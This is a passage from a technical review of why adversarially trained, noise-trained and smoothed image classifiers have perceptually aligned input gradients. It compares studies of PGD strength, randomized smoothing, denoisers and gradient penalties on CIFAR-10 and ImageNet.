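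The large-perturbation test used PGD with a limit of 32/255 to push images away from their true class. This produced random noise for the ordinary network. For the adversarially trained networks, it often produced images that resembled another class, with a cat turning into a dog, a frog into a deer and a truck into a car.

Aggarwal and colleagues made these judgements themselves, by eye, from a few example images, and did not rank the four networks. The images are good evidence that something recognisable appears at 1/255, but not that the gradients are as good there as at 8/255. The same test on Restricted ImageNet adds little, because that network's training perturbation had a size of 2. If that is an L2 size, it is twice the one Tsipras and colleagues used.

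The 1/255 network is also more robust than it looks in the last column of the table. It classified about a third of the images correctly under an attack four times as large as those it trained on, while the ordinary network got almost none right. Aggarwal and colleagues did not report the 1/255 network's accuracy under attacks of 1/255, but it would presumably have done much better.

### Tasks in which small perturbations did best

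Aggarwal and colleagues also tested whether such networks are useful for locating objects. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled by species, and used each network's heat map to draw a box around the bird. They did not use the true boxes in training. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the area the two boxes covered together.

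| Training size | Species correct | Box correct, species given | Species and box correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 81.12% | 60.37% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 78.69% | 77.93% | 61.03% |
| 1 | 75.88% | 74.55% | 55.89% |
| 2 | 70.02% | 69.93% | 50.10% |

The smallest size, 0.5, did best. Larger sizes cause more classification errors, but this doesn't fully explain the result, because the boxes also got worse when the network was given the right species. Aggarwal and colleagues did not state the norm or unit of these sizes, but 0.5 is small under either likely reading. If it is an L-infinity size of 0.5/255, it allows an L2 length of at most 0.76 on a 224-by-224 colour image.

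They also did not specify how they computed the heat maps. The earlier localization methods they cite mostly use class activation mapping, which takes the location from a late layer of the network rather than from the input gradient. The result may therefore reflect better internal features without measuring the input gradient.

Moderate sizes also did best when a network classified digits from a dataset it had never seen. Networks trained on SVHN and tested on MNIST scored 54.0% after ordinary training, between 75.7% and 77.3% at the three smaller sizes, and 69.3% at 8/255. For networks trained on MNIST and tested on USPS, another set of handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.4% at a training size of 0.1, then fell to 74.0% at 0.3. Training on images with random noise gave nearly the same gains at the smallest strengths (74.7% on MNIST and 80.3% on USPS), so the gains do not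 depend on adversarial attacks.

### Three regimes of training strength

Srinivas and colleagues tested a much wider range of strengths and measured alignment numerically instead of judging it by eye. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using three methods, varying the strength of each: L2 PGD, a penalty on the gradient norm, and random noise added to the images. A fourth method penalised changes in the output under noise. The curves for the first three methods show the mean and range over ten random seeds.

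They measured alignment by using LPIPS to compare each network's gradient with the diffusion score. For the main CIFAR-10 curves, they summed the gradients of all ten class scores and compared the result with the score from a diffusion model that ignores class labels. This sum is questionable because it can change while every prediction stays the same. However, they repeated the comparison using the gradient of the predicted class and a diffusion model that uses labels, and found the same pattern.

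They also measured how strongly each network reacts to changes along the image manifold and away from it. For this they trained an autoencoder that compresses each CIFAR-10 image to 128 numbers. Small changes to those numbers move the rebuilt image in 128 directions, which approximate the manifold near that image. The other 2,944 directions of the 3,072-dimensional pixel space lead off it. The measurement then has three steps:

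1. Draw a random noise vector and project it onto the 128 directions, or onto the remaining ones.
2. Add the projected noise $u$ to the image $x$, at a fixed size.
3. Record how far the network's output moves, $\|f(x+u) - f(x)\|_2$.

A gradient pointing in a random direction would have about 96% of its squared length off the manifold, because most directions lead off it. So a gradient that lies mostly along the manifold is very unlikely to arise by chance.

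The networks passed through three regimes as the training strength increased, which Srinivas and colleagues call weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness. "Bayes-aligned" refers to the Bayes classifier, the best possible classifier for the data.

| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Similarity to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Higher than along the manifold, but falling | Roughly constant | High | Low, rising |
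| Bayes-aligned | Lower than along the manifold | Roughly constant | Still high | Reaches its peak |
| Excessive | Still falling | Falling | Drops steeply | Falling |

The curves have two turning points. At the first, sensitivity off the manifold drops below sensitivity along it. At the second, sensitivity along the manifold starts to fall, and accuracy falls with it. Srinivas and colleagues plotted these points without giving numerical values, so their results do not yield a recommended epsilon. The turning points came in the same order for L2 PGD, the gradient penalty and noise. Similarity also rose and then fell in networks trained on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, but it only rose in the pretrained networks for full-size ImageNet.

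### Why alignment might peak

Srinivas and colleagues explain the pattern by how training affects the gradient's parts along and off the manifold. Because the two parts are perpendicular, a gradient penalty of weight $\lambda$ is the sum of a penalty on each:

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\|\nabla_x f\|^2 = \underbrace{\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\|\nabla_x^{\text{on}} f\|^2}_{\text{along the manifold}} + \underbrace{\lambda\|\nabla_x^{\text{off}} f\|^2}_{\text{off the manifold}}.$$

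The training images lie on the manifold, so the network can become less sensitive to off-manifold changes and still classify those images equally well. It must stay sensitive to changes along the manifold, because some of them turn one class into another. Training with small perturbations therefore removes mainly the off-manifold part of the gradient, and the rest points towards other realistic images. Larger perturbations also suppress the part needed for classification, which lowers accuracy and takes the network further from the Bayes classifier.

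This explains the rise in alignment better than the fall. Suppose the gradient has a part of length 3 along the manifold and a part of length 4 off it, so 64% of its squared length is off the manifold. Shrinking the off-manifold part to 1 reduces that share to 10%. If stronger training then halves both parts, the share stays at 10% and the gradient's direction does not change. For alignment to fall, excessive training must also change the gradient's direction, for example by removing the features that best separate the classes. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge having no rigorous theory of why robust training has these effects.

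The measure of alignment also risks being circular. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that gradients look meaningful when they lie on the manifold, and they test this by comparing gradients with the output of a model of the image distribution, which favours directions along the manifold by design. They also chose the noise level by how good the score looked, which adds to the risk. A different level would give a smoother or sharper reference, which might match networks trained at a different strength and so move the peak. They showed example gradients from all three regimes, and those near the peak look the most meaningful, but they did not ask independent viewers to judge them.

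### Tests without a diffusion model

Two studies varied the training size and measured gradients without a diffusion score. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, adapted the remove-and-retrain test. They ranked the pixels of each image by the strength of the gradient, then made one dataset that kept only the top $k$ percent and another that kept only the bottom $k$ percent. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the difference in test accuracy between new networks trained on the two:

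$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k).$$

A positive DiffROAR value means that the pixels with the strongest gradients carry more information about the class than those with the weakest. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the value was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, so the pixels with the weakest gradients were more informative. Adversarially trained networks had positive values. Larger training perturbations increased DiffROAR at every $k$, for both L2 and L-infinity attacks, on these two datasets, SVHN and Fashion MNIST. Kim and colleagues had found that their retraining scores rose similarly, while accuracy fell.

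In DiffROAR, as in other retraining tests, the positions of the retained pixels can reveal the class. This matters less at $k = 50\%$, because the top and bottom halves are complements and their positions carry the same information. At 10%, the two sets are not complements, so their positions may carry different information. DiffROAR also uses only the gradient's magnitude, not its sign, so its steady rise does not contradict a peak in similarity to the score. The networks may also not have reached the excessive regime.

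Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, had people judge the generated images. They used four ImageNet ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and three trained against L2 attacks of size 1, 3 and 10 respectively. They used each network to change photographs towards a chosen class, such as a dog towards a bird, and in most tests kept the change to an L2 size of 30 or less. Online participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories.

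With the network trained at size 3 and an image perturbation of size 30, participants chose the prescribed category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. The network trained at size 10 also worked well. The one trained at size 1 was far less effective, and the ordinary network had no effect.

Gaziv and colleagues ranked the networks by the smallest perturbation that shifted people's choices by more than 10%. The network trained with perturbations of size 3 came first, and the one trained with size 10 was a close second. The one trained with size 1 did worse than blending in a photograph of the target class. The researchers say they calculated the perturbation sizes over a range of 0 to 30, but they report 196 for the size 1 network and 47 for blending, so the ranking is more reliable than those two values.

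The goal of a second experiment was only to make the original category unrecognisable. When the network trained at size 3 was used to make changes of size 30 to the images, about 90% of responses differed from the original category. The networks trained at sizes 1 and 10 were less effective for the same amount of change to the image.

These experiments are strong evidence that training at 3 produces more useful gradients than training at 1. The evidence for a decline at larger sizes is weaker, because it comes from a small difference between 3 and 10, with nothing tested in between. It also applies only to L2 training. Images from L-infinity-trained networks shifted people's choices significantly less.

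### How the findings fit together

The results of Aggarwal and colleagues are compatible with a gradual rise. The most obvious visual change, from noise to a recognisable outline, can happen early, while a numerical measure also captures later improvements that are hard to see. Their strongest training lowered clean accuracy by less than four points, so they probably never reached the range where accuracy drops steeply, and all four of their networks could lie on the rising part of the curve.

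Aggarwal and colleagues also used an easier image-making test than Gaziv and colleagues. They let each image move to whichever wrong class was easiest to reach, which may be why cats turned into dogs, whereas Gaziv and colleagues prescribed the class. Aggarwal and colleagues also let each colour value change by up to 32/255, while Gaziv and colleagues' L2 limit of 30 allows about 20/255 per value if the change is spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image. A weakly trained network can therefore produce an occasional convincing image under a loose limit and still do badly when the change must be small and reach a given class.

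### Why a tiny perturbation can matter

Recent work by Lunk and colleagues helps explain the early change. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training with small L-infinity perturbations kept clean accuracy close to that of ordinary training, but the gradients had a much lower L1 norm and more entries near zero. Results were almost identical across five random seeds, and their ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

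Their theorem suggests that this happens because ordinary training does little to favor perceptually aligned gradients among equally accurate classifiers, so even a very weak penalty can determine which classifier it selects. But the theorem requires the dataset and the network to grow as the perturbation shrinks, so it does not guarantee that an arbitrarily small perturbation has any effect on a fixed dataset.

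*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. It uses the Gini index to measure how concentrated gradients are, where 0 means all entries are equally strong and values near 1 mean a few dominate. Training at 1/255 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, raised the index only from 0.51 to 0.53 but cut clean accuracy from 96.3% to 70.8%, a far larger loss than Aggarwal and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10 at the same perturbation size. The attack's step size was also twice its perturbation limit. The small gain may therefore reflect this training set-up more than the effect of small perturbations in general.

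Shah and colleagues built a dataset that shows how the necessary perturbation size can depend on the data. Each example has ten entries. One of the first five is $+1$ or $-1$, which gives the label, and the rest are zero. After ordinary training, the gradient was equally strong at all five positions where the label could appear. After training against L-infinity attacks of size 0.35, it was strong only at the one where the label did appear.

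A classifier that adds up the first five entries has the same kind of gradient as the ordinarily trained network. An attacker who can change every entry by $\epsilon$ reduces its margin from 1 to $1 - 5\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the margin is still 0.5, so the classifier makes no errors and training pushes only weakly to change it. Above $\epsilon = 0.2$ the attacker can flip every prediction. At $\epsilon = 0.35$ the network has to ignore entries of magnitude 0.35 or less, and its gradient at the four empty positions drops to zero.

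With 50 possible positions instead of five, the same classifier would fail at any perturbation size above 0.02. Objects in a photograph can also appear in many places, which may be one reason why a perturbation of 1/255 can have a visible effect. But an object covers many pixels, which makes the simple classifier harder to defeat. If the object covers 10 of the 50 positions, the attacker again needs a perturbation larger than 0.2.

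## Randomized smoothing and training on noisy images

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks trained on attacked images, so aligned gradients could be a by-product of those attacks. Randomized smoothing is one way to check this, because it makes a classifier robust with random noise and needs no attacks during training. When Kaur and colleagues used it to make large-perturbation images, features of the target class appeared again.

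### How smoothing makes a classifier robust

Randomized smoothing starts from a base network $f$, which turns an image into class probabilities. The smoothed classifier averages these probabilities over noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value. Researchers cannot compute the average over all noisy copies of an image exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it from a finite number of copies. The base network also has to recognise objects despite the noise, so researchers usually train it on noisy images.

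Unlike adversarial training, smoothing comes with a guarantee. Shifting the image slightly barely changes the mixture of noisy copies, so the average cannot change abruptly. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest averaged probabilities, no perturbation with an L2 length below

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

can change the predicted class. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.05$, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.64, so $r = 0.73$. More noise extends the guarantee as long as the probabilities hold up, but it also makes images harder to classify.

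### Images from a smoothed ImageNet network

Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs, with a noise level of 0.5 in most experiments. That is half the full range of pixel values. Starting from a photograph $x_0$, they looked for the image within an L2 distance of 40 that had the highest average score for a target class $t$:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x-x_0\|_2 \le 40} \; \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[z_t(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

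Generating each image took 300 PGD steps, each using the average gradient over 20 noisy copies. The objective averages the class scores before the softmax, whereas the guarantee applies to averaged probabilities, so the images come from a classifier that is closely related to the certified one but not identical to it.

An ordinary network produced a grainy version of the starting photograph, while the smoothed network and an adversarially trained one both produced recognisable features of the target class. The comparison with the ordinary network is not perfectly matched, because its PGD steps were four times as large and did not average over noise. The smoothed network could also generate images from the kind of blurry random starting image that Santurkar and colleagues had used, but the results often lacked overall coherence.

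A perturbation of size 40 is far beyond what the guarantee covers, even though noise at level 0.5 has a larger L2 length, about $0.5 \times 388 = 194$ on a 224-by-224 colour image. The noise is spread over 150,528 directions and typically moves the image by only about 0.5 in any one of them. Moving the image by 40 in a single direction moves it 80 standard deviations, so training on noise hardly prepares the network for such images.

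Kaur and colleagues compared noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 on randomly chosen photographs and target classes. At high noise, the procedure tended to produce a single coherent object, while at low noise it scattered features of the target class across the image.

A likely reason is that heavy noise hides small details but leaves large shapes visible. Averaging over $n$ pixels reduces the noise's standard deviation from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. At $\sigma = 0.25$, a patch that is 0.2 brighter than its surroundings stands out by two standard deviations if it covers about six pixels. At $\sigma = 1.0$, it must cover 100. A network trained at the higher noise level therefore has to rely on larger structures, and its gradient should favour them too. Kaur and colleagues did not test this explanation.

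They varied two other choices and judged the results by eye:

- **Number of noisy copies.** Using more than 20 copies per step made little difference. With a single copy, the images looked slightly less developed. One terrier, for example, had fewer ears.

- **Training of the base network.** They tried a base network from SmoothAdv, a method that attacks the smoothed classifier during training. It has much better certified accuracy than a network trained only on noise, but the images were of similar quality.

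The advantage of the averaged class score over the cross-entropy loss may come from how the averaging works. For cross-entropy, the estimated gradient is

$$-\nabla_x \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_t(x+\varepsilon_i)\Big) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{f_t(x+\varepsilon_i)}{\sum_j f_t(x+\varepsilon_j)}\,\nabla_x \log f_t(x+\varepsilon_i).$$

Each noisy copy is weighted by the classifier's target-class probability for that copy. Early on, when the target is unlikely, one or two copies can dominate. Averaging the class scores instead gives all 20 copies equal weight.

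The main base network was not trained on adversarial examples, so these images show that aligned gradients, in the sense of generation, do not require adversarial training. Kaur and colleagues chose that network to make this point. They also suggested that aligned gradients may be a general property of robust classifiers, but their experiments cannot establish this. The experiments cover one more training method, on one architecture and one dataset, and Gaussian smoothing protects mainly against L2 attacks. A classifier made robust in some other way could still have noisy gradients.

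### How averaging changes the gradient

For any fixed noise vector $\varepsilon$, the function $f(x+\varepsilon)$ is just a shifted copy of $f$, and its gradient at $x$ is the gradient of $f$ at the noisy image. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\varepsilon\, f(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

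The first equality justifies averaging the gradients of noisy copies. The last expression follows from a standard identity for Gaussian noise and contains no derivative of the network. Its entry for a pixel is large when brighter noise at that pixel tends to go with a higher output. The smoothed gradient therefore measures how the network responds to changes the size of the noise, not only to infinitesimal ones.

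A one-dimensional example shows what averaging removes. Let $f(x) = \sin(wx)$, where a larger frequency $w$ means faster oscillation, and add noise of standard deviation $s$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sin(w(x+\varepsilon))\big] = e^{-s^2w^2/2}\sin(wx),$$

so smoothing multiplies both the function and its gradient by $e^{-s^2w^2/2}$. At $s = 0.5$, a frequency of 1 keeps $e^{-0.125}$, or 88%, of its gradient. A frequency of 10 keeps $e^{-12.5}$, or about 0.0004%.

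Smoothing matters because differentiation amplifies fast oscillations. The function $\sin(x) + 0.2\sin(10x)$ consists mostly of the slow wave, but its gradient is $\cos(x) + 2\cos(10x)$, in which the fast wave is twice as large as the slow one. After smoothing at $s = 0.5$, the gradient is approximately $0.88\cos(x)$.

Real networks appear to have such fast oscillations. Smilkov and colleagues took a photograph, added noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, and followed the gradient at one pixel along the straight line between the two images. It changed sharply, although the two images looked identical and the network classified every image on the line correctly.

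Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describe the two effects as a pair of filters. Taking the gradient amplifies high frequencies and averaging over noise suppresses them, so a smoothed gradient mainly shows the frequencies in between. In the sine example, the combined factor $w\,e^{-s^2w^2/2}$ is largest at $w = 1/s$. For the three noise levels of Kaur and colleagues, it would peak at frequencies of 4, 2 and 1.

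A gradient map therefore depends on the noise level as well as on the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues showed this for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients. They warn that someone who adjusts the noise until the map looks right may merely confirm their own expectations.

However, the band-pass formula for squared gradients does not fit the sine example. The square of $w\cos(wx)$ averages to about $w^2/2$ at high frequencies, so squaring before averaging does not remove the fast wave. The filter argument is sound for plain averages, which are the ones that correspond to a smoothed network.

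These frequencies also describe how the output varies as a pixel value changes, not how brightness varies across the image. Removing the high ones explains why the gradient becomes less erratic, but not why what remains looks like a dog when the target class is "dog".

### Training on noise and averaging over noise

For randomized smoothing, Kaur and colleagues trained the base network on noisy images and then averaged its gradients over noise. Either step might be responsible for the aligned gradients.

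Training on noise can smooth a network by itself. For a small noise level, the average loss over noisy copies of a training image is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[L(x+\varepsilon)\big] \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The extra term penalises curvature. It is large when the loss is low at the training image but high just beside it, so training favours a loss that varies more slowly. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) similarly concludes from a frequency analysis that noise during training penalises high-frequency content, particularly in the layers near the output. Training with noise therefore pushes the weights towards the kind of function that averaging would otherwise produce after training.

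There is also a proposed theoretical link between noise training and the score. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, rewrote the extra term, averaged over the data, as

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)\big],$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the network gives to the true class. They took this as further evidence that robust training has generative properties. But training minimises the loss, so it pushes this product down. As Pang and colleagues note, it encourages the network's gradient to point in the direction of the *negative* score. A gradient that paints class features should do the opposite, and for the best possible classifier the product is on average positive or zero. The theorem therefore explains why noise training makes a network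 smoother, but not why its gradients would become aligned. Pang and colleagues themselves do not present their explanations as conclusive.

Smilkov and colleagues ran the closest experimental test of training on noise and averaging gradients over noise. They tested each method alone, both together, and neither, on a small MNIST network and on Inception, a large ImageNet network. Each method made the gradient maps cleaner, and using both gave the most coherent maps. They described the two effects as apparently additive.

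They judged only gradient maps, by eye. The table sets their results beside the large-perturbation images of Kaur and colleagues.

| Trained on noise | Gradients averaged over noise | Gradient maps (Smilkov and colleagues) | Large-perturbation images (Kaur and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Noisy | Grainy copy of the starting image |
| No | Yes | Cleaner | Not tested |
| Yes | No | Cleaner | Not tested; one noisy copy per step gave slightly less developed images |
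| Yes | Yes | Most coherent | Features of the target class |

No published experiment appears to have made large-perturbation images with all four combinations, so how much each ingredient contributes to generation is unknown. The images made with one noisy copy per step suggest that heavy averaging at each step is unnecessary. But they don't rule out a role for averaging across steps, because with new noise at each of 300 steps, the errors of the individual gradients partly cancel. A proper test would follow the gradient of the noise-trained network with no added noise.

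The effect of averaging without noise training is even less certain. The lowest noise level Kaur and colleagues tested was 25% of the pixel range, above the 10% to 20% that worked best for SmoothGrad. An ordinary network isn't trained on images with that much noise. Averaging its gradients over them would give a smooth result, but the network probably misclassifies many of those images.

### Evidence from networks trained on noise alone

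Results for noise-trained networks without averaging are mixed. The most favourable come from the CIFAR-10 networks of Srinivas and colleagues, which apparently used no averaging. These networks' gradients came closest to the diffusion score at intermediate noise levels.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, found no comparable benefit from random perturbations. They started from an image of pure noise and changed it by following gradients until a chosen layer of the network responded almost exactly as it did to a real photograph. People then tried to recognise the result, choosing among 16 categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". If the network is insensitive to features that people rely on, the image can produce nearly the same response in that layer as the photograph and still look like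 noise to people.

People could rarely recognise images matched at late layers of ordinary ResNet-50 and AlexNet networks. Adversarial training made these images much easier to recognise. Feather and colleagues also trained control networks on random perturbations of the same type and size as the adversarial ones. Images from these control networks were significantly less recognisable than those from the adversarially trained networks in every comparison, with 20 participants per architecture.

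This is strong evidence that small random perturbations cannot replace adversarial ones, but much weaker evidence about the noise used in smoothing. An L2 perturbation of size 3, one of the sizes at which Feather and colleagues measured robustness, is only about 2/255 per pixel value when spread evenly. Kaur and colleagues used noise about 65 times larger. The test also requires matching the responses of a whole layer instead of raising one class score, so a network could do badly on it and still produce features of a target class.

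Feather and colleagues then tested whether image smoothness alone explains the benefit of adversarial training. They generated images from the ordinary AlexNet while penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. People recognised these images more often than those made without the penalty, but less often than images from an adversarially trained network, so smoothness explains only part of the benefit.

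Some image generators use classifier guidance, in which the gradient of a separate classifier steers each denoising step of a diffusion model towards a chosen class. Because that classifier has to work on partly denoised images, developers train it on images at every noise level. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) proposes replacing it with an adversarially trained classifier, arguing that robust gradients have generative abilities that ordinary classifiers lack. This proposal is further evidence that noise training alone doesn't produce the best possible gradients.

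### Smoothing with a denoiser

Denoised smoothing, another certified method, avoids training the classifier on noisy images. It adds noise to the image, removes most of it with a denoiser, and passes the result to the classifier. The same certificate applies because the denoiser and the classifier together act as the base network.

Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2023), in *DiffAug*, examined the gradients of such a combination. They trained classifiers on images that they had first made noisy and then cleaned with a single step of a diffusion model. When they computed the gradient through both the classifier and the denoiser, with respect to the noisy image, it resembled the object in the photograph. They attributed this mainly to the denoiser. By the chain rule, the gradient of the combination is the classifier's own gradient multiplied by the derivative of the denoiser. For an ideal denoiser,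 that derivative is

$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}[m \mid x],$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the denoised image and $m$ ranges over the clean images that could have produced the noisy image $x$ (up to a rescaling that some diffusion models apply).

The covariance describes how these possible clean images differ from each other. Multiplying the gradient by it strengthens the parts that correspond to plausible changes in the image and weakens the rest. If two neighbouring pixels always brighten and darken together in these images, a classifier gradient of $(3, -1)$ becomes a multiple of $(1, 1)$, since only their shared brightness can vary. The result looks more natural even though the classifier has not changed.

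Denoised smoothing therefore complicates the claim that robust classifiers have aligned gradients. The combination of denoiser and classifier is robust and its gradient is aligned, but much of the alignment may come from what the denoiser has learned about images in general. An ordinary classifier behind the same denoiser might show a similar effect.

Sastry and colleagues also compared two classifiers for guiding a diffusion model. One saw only noisy images, while the other saw each noisy image together with its denoised version. The second classifier's gradients looked more structured and closer to the photograph. Images generated with it also had a better (lower) Fréchet Inception Distance, at 2.34 against 2.81 on CIFAR-10 and 5.24 against 5.44 on ImageNet. However, the second classifier was also about two percentage points more accurate on noisy test images, so better gradients may not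 be the only reason for the improvement. The comparison also included no classifier trained on clean images, so it doesn't show that the first classifier's gradients were poor by ordinary standards.

### Other kinds of noise

Smoothing can also use noise that isn't Gaussian. In the sine example, uniform noise between −0.87 and 0.87 has the same standard deviation as the Gaussian noise, 0.5. Both keep 88% of the gradient at a frequency of 1, but at a frequency of 10 uniform noise keeps 8% and Gaussian noise keeps almost none. Uniform noise should therefore also clean up gradients, though less thoroughly.

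Some kinds of noise protect against different threat models. Kaur and colleagues cite a smoothing method that certifies predictions against changes to a limited number of pixels, however large each change is. They made images only with Gaussian smoothing, and it appears that no one has tested whether classifiers smoothed this other way also generate features of a target class.

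## Gradient and Jacobian penalties compared with adversarial training on CIFAR-10

Averaging over noise makes a classifier's output change more slowly as the image changes. A training penalty on the gradient is meant to do the same directly, without noise or attacks. *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers* (Helland and VanHoudnos, 2020) compared such penalties with adversarial training to find which methods produce recognisable large-perturbation images. It concluded that training which makes the network smooth and places its decision boundary well is enough to produce them.

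### Eight versions of one network

Helland and VanHoudnos trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 eight times, changing only the objective. Every run used the same random seed and 15-epoch recipe. The objectives that involved an attack used an L-infinity threat model at 8/255.

| Training method | What training minimises | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Loss on unaltered images | – |
| Distillation | Loss against the softened predictions of an earlier network | Temperature 100 |
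| Gradient penalty | Ordinary loss plus the L1 norm of its input gradient | Weight 64 × 8/255 |
| Fisher penalty (a Jacobian-type penalty) | Ordinary loss plus a weighted sum of squared derivatives of all class probabilities | Weight ½ × (8/255)² |
| FGSM | Loss after a single sign step | Random starting point |
| PGD | Loss after a multi-step attack | 7 steps |
| TRADES | Ordinary loss plus the largest change in the predictions that an attack can cause | Weight 6, 7 steps |
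| TRADES, heavily weighted | The same | Weight 10,000, 7 steps |

Distillation trains one network, then trains a second to reproduce the first one's class probabilities. Both networks divide their class scores by a temperature before the softmax, which brings the probabilities closer together. Researchers proposed distillation as a defence, but stronger attacks defeated it, so Helland and VanHoudnos counted the distilled network as undefended.

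TRADES comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. In the form that Helland and VanHoudnos analysed, it minimises

$$L(x,y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities and the KL divergence measures how far one such list is from another. The first term favours correct predictions on unaltered images. The second penalises any change of prediction within the threat model, whether or not the prediction was correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the two lists in the opposite order, which makes no difference to the approximation below.

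### How an attack becomes a penalty

PGD training and TRADES both turn into penalties when the perturbation is small. For PGD training against L-infinity attacks, the penalty is $\epsilon$ times the L1 norm of the loss gradient, as the dual-norm calculation showed. With cross-entropy loss, this can also be written as

$$\frac{\epsilon}{f_y}\,\|\nabla_x f_y\|_1,$$

where $f_y$ is the probability of the true class. The factor $1/f_y$ makes the penalty heaviest on images that the network classifies wrongly or with little confidence.

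The TRADES term needs a second-order expansion. The divergence is zero when $\delta = 0$ and can never be negative, so it has no first-order part. What remains is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k f_k\,(\delta \cdot \nabla_x \log f_k)^2.$$

This is half of $\delta^\top F\delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. PGD training penalises only the gradient for the true class, whereas TRADES penalises the gradients for all classes, weighted by their probabilities. That makes the TRADES term a kind of Jacobian penalty.

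The worst $\delta$ in this sum is hard to find, so Helland and VanHoudnos trained with a simpler penalty:

$$\frac{\beta\epsilon^2}{2}\sum_k f_k\,\|\nabla_x \log f_k\|_2^2.$$

They state that the Fisher penalty is an upper bound on the TRADES term for L-infinity attacks, but this is true only for L2 attacks. If every pixel value increases or decreases by $\epsilon$ at random, the average of $(\delta \cdot g)^2$ is exactly $\epsilon^2\|g\|_2^2$, where $\delta$ is the change to the image and $g$ is the gradient. The Fisher penalty therefore measures the average effect of random noise, and the worst case is at least as large. For the three-pixel gradient $(2, 2, 1)$, the average is $9\epsilon^2$ and the worst case is $(2+2+1)^2\epsilon^2 = 25\epsilon^2$. For a CIFAR-10 gradient with 3,072 equal entries, the worst case is 3,072 times the average. This makes the Fisher penalty closer to training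 against random noise of size 8/255 than to TRADES.

The weights don't match either. The expansion of PGD training gives the gradient penalty a weight of $\epsilon$, but Helland and VanHoudnos used $64\epsilon$. They set $\beta$ to 1 for the Fisher penalty but to 6 for TRADES. Both penalties limit the slope only at the training image, while PGD searches the region around it, where the slope may be quite different. Training with either penalty is best seen as a separate method, related to PGD training and TRADES but not a close approximation of them.

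### Images made from noise

To make the images, Helland and VanHoudnos started from random noise and took 2,048 signed-gradient steps of size 2/255 towards each of the ten classes, with no limit on the total perturbation. These steps could move a pixel across its full range 16 times. They measured robustness separately, using 50-step PGD attacks of up to 50/255.

| Training method | Accuracy under attack | Images made from noise |
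|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Falls quickly to zero | Unrecognisable, though a few (bird, ship) make sense to someone who knows the target |
| Distillation | Falls quickly to zero | More patterns, but rarely enough to identify the class |
| Gradient penalty | Intermediate | Parts of objects: tyres, a bird's head and tail, antler-like shapes, a mast and water |
| Fisher penalty | Intermediate | Similar features, but scattered |
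| FGSM | High | Clearer objects, especially the dog |
| PGD | High | Clearer objects, especially the deer and the truck |
| TRADES, weight 6 | Highest | Less recognisable than with FGSM or PGD |
| TRADES, weight 10,000 | Not measured | No recognisable objects |

Penalties can therefore produce class features without any attacks during training, but in this experiment they worked less well than FGSM or PGD training. Heavier penalties might not have closed the gap, because the two penalised networks were already less accurate on unaltered images than those FGSM, PGD and TRADES networks that had usable accuracy.

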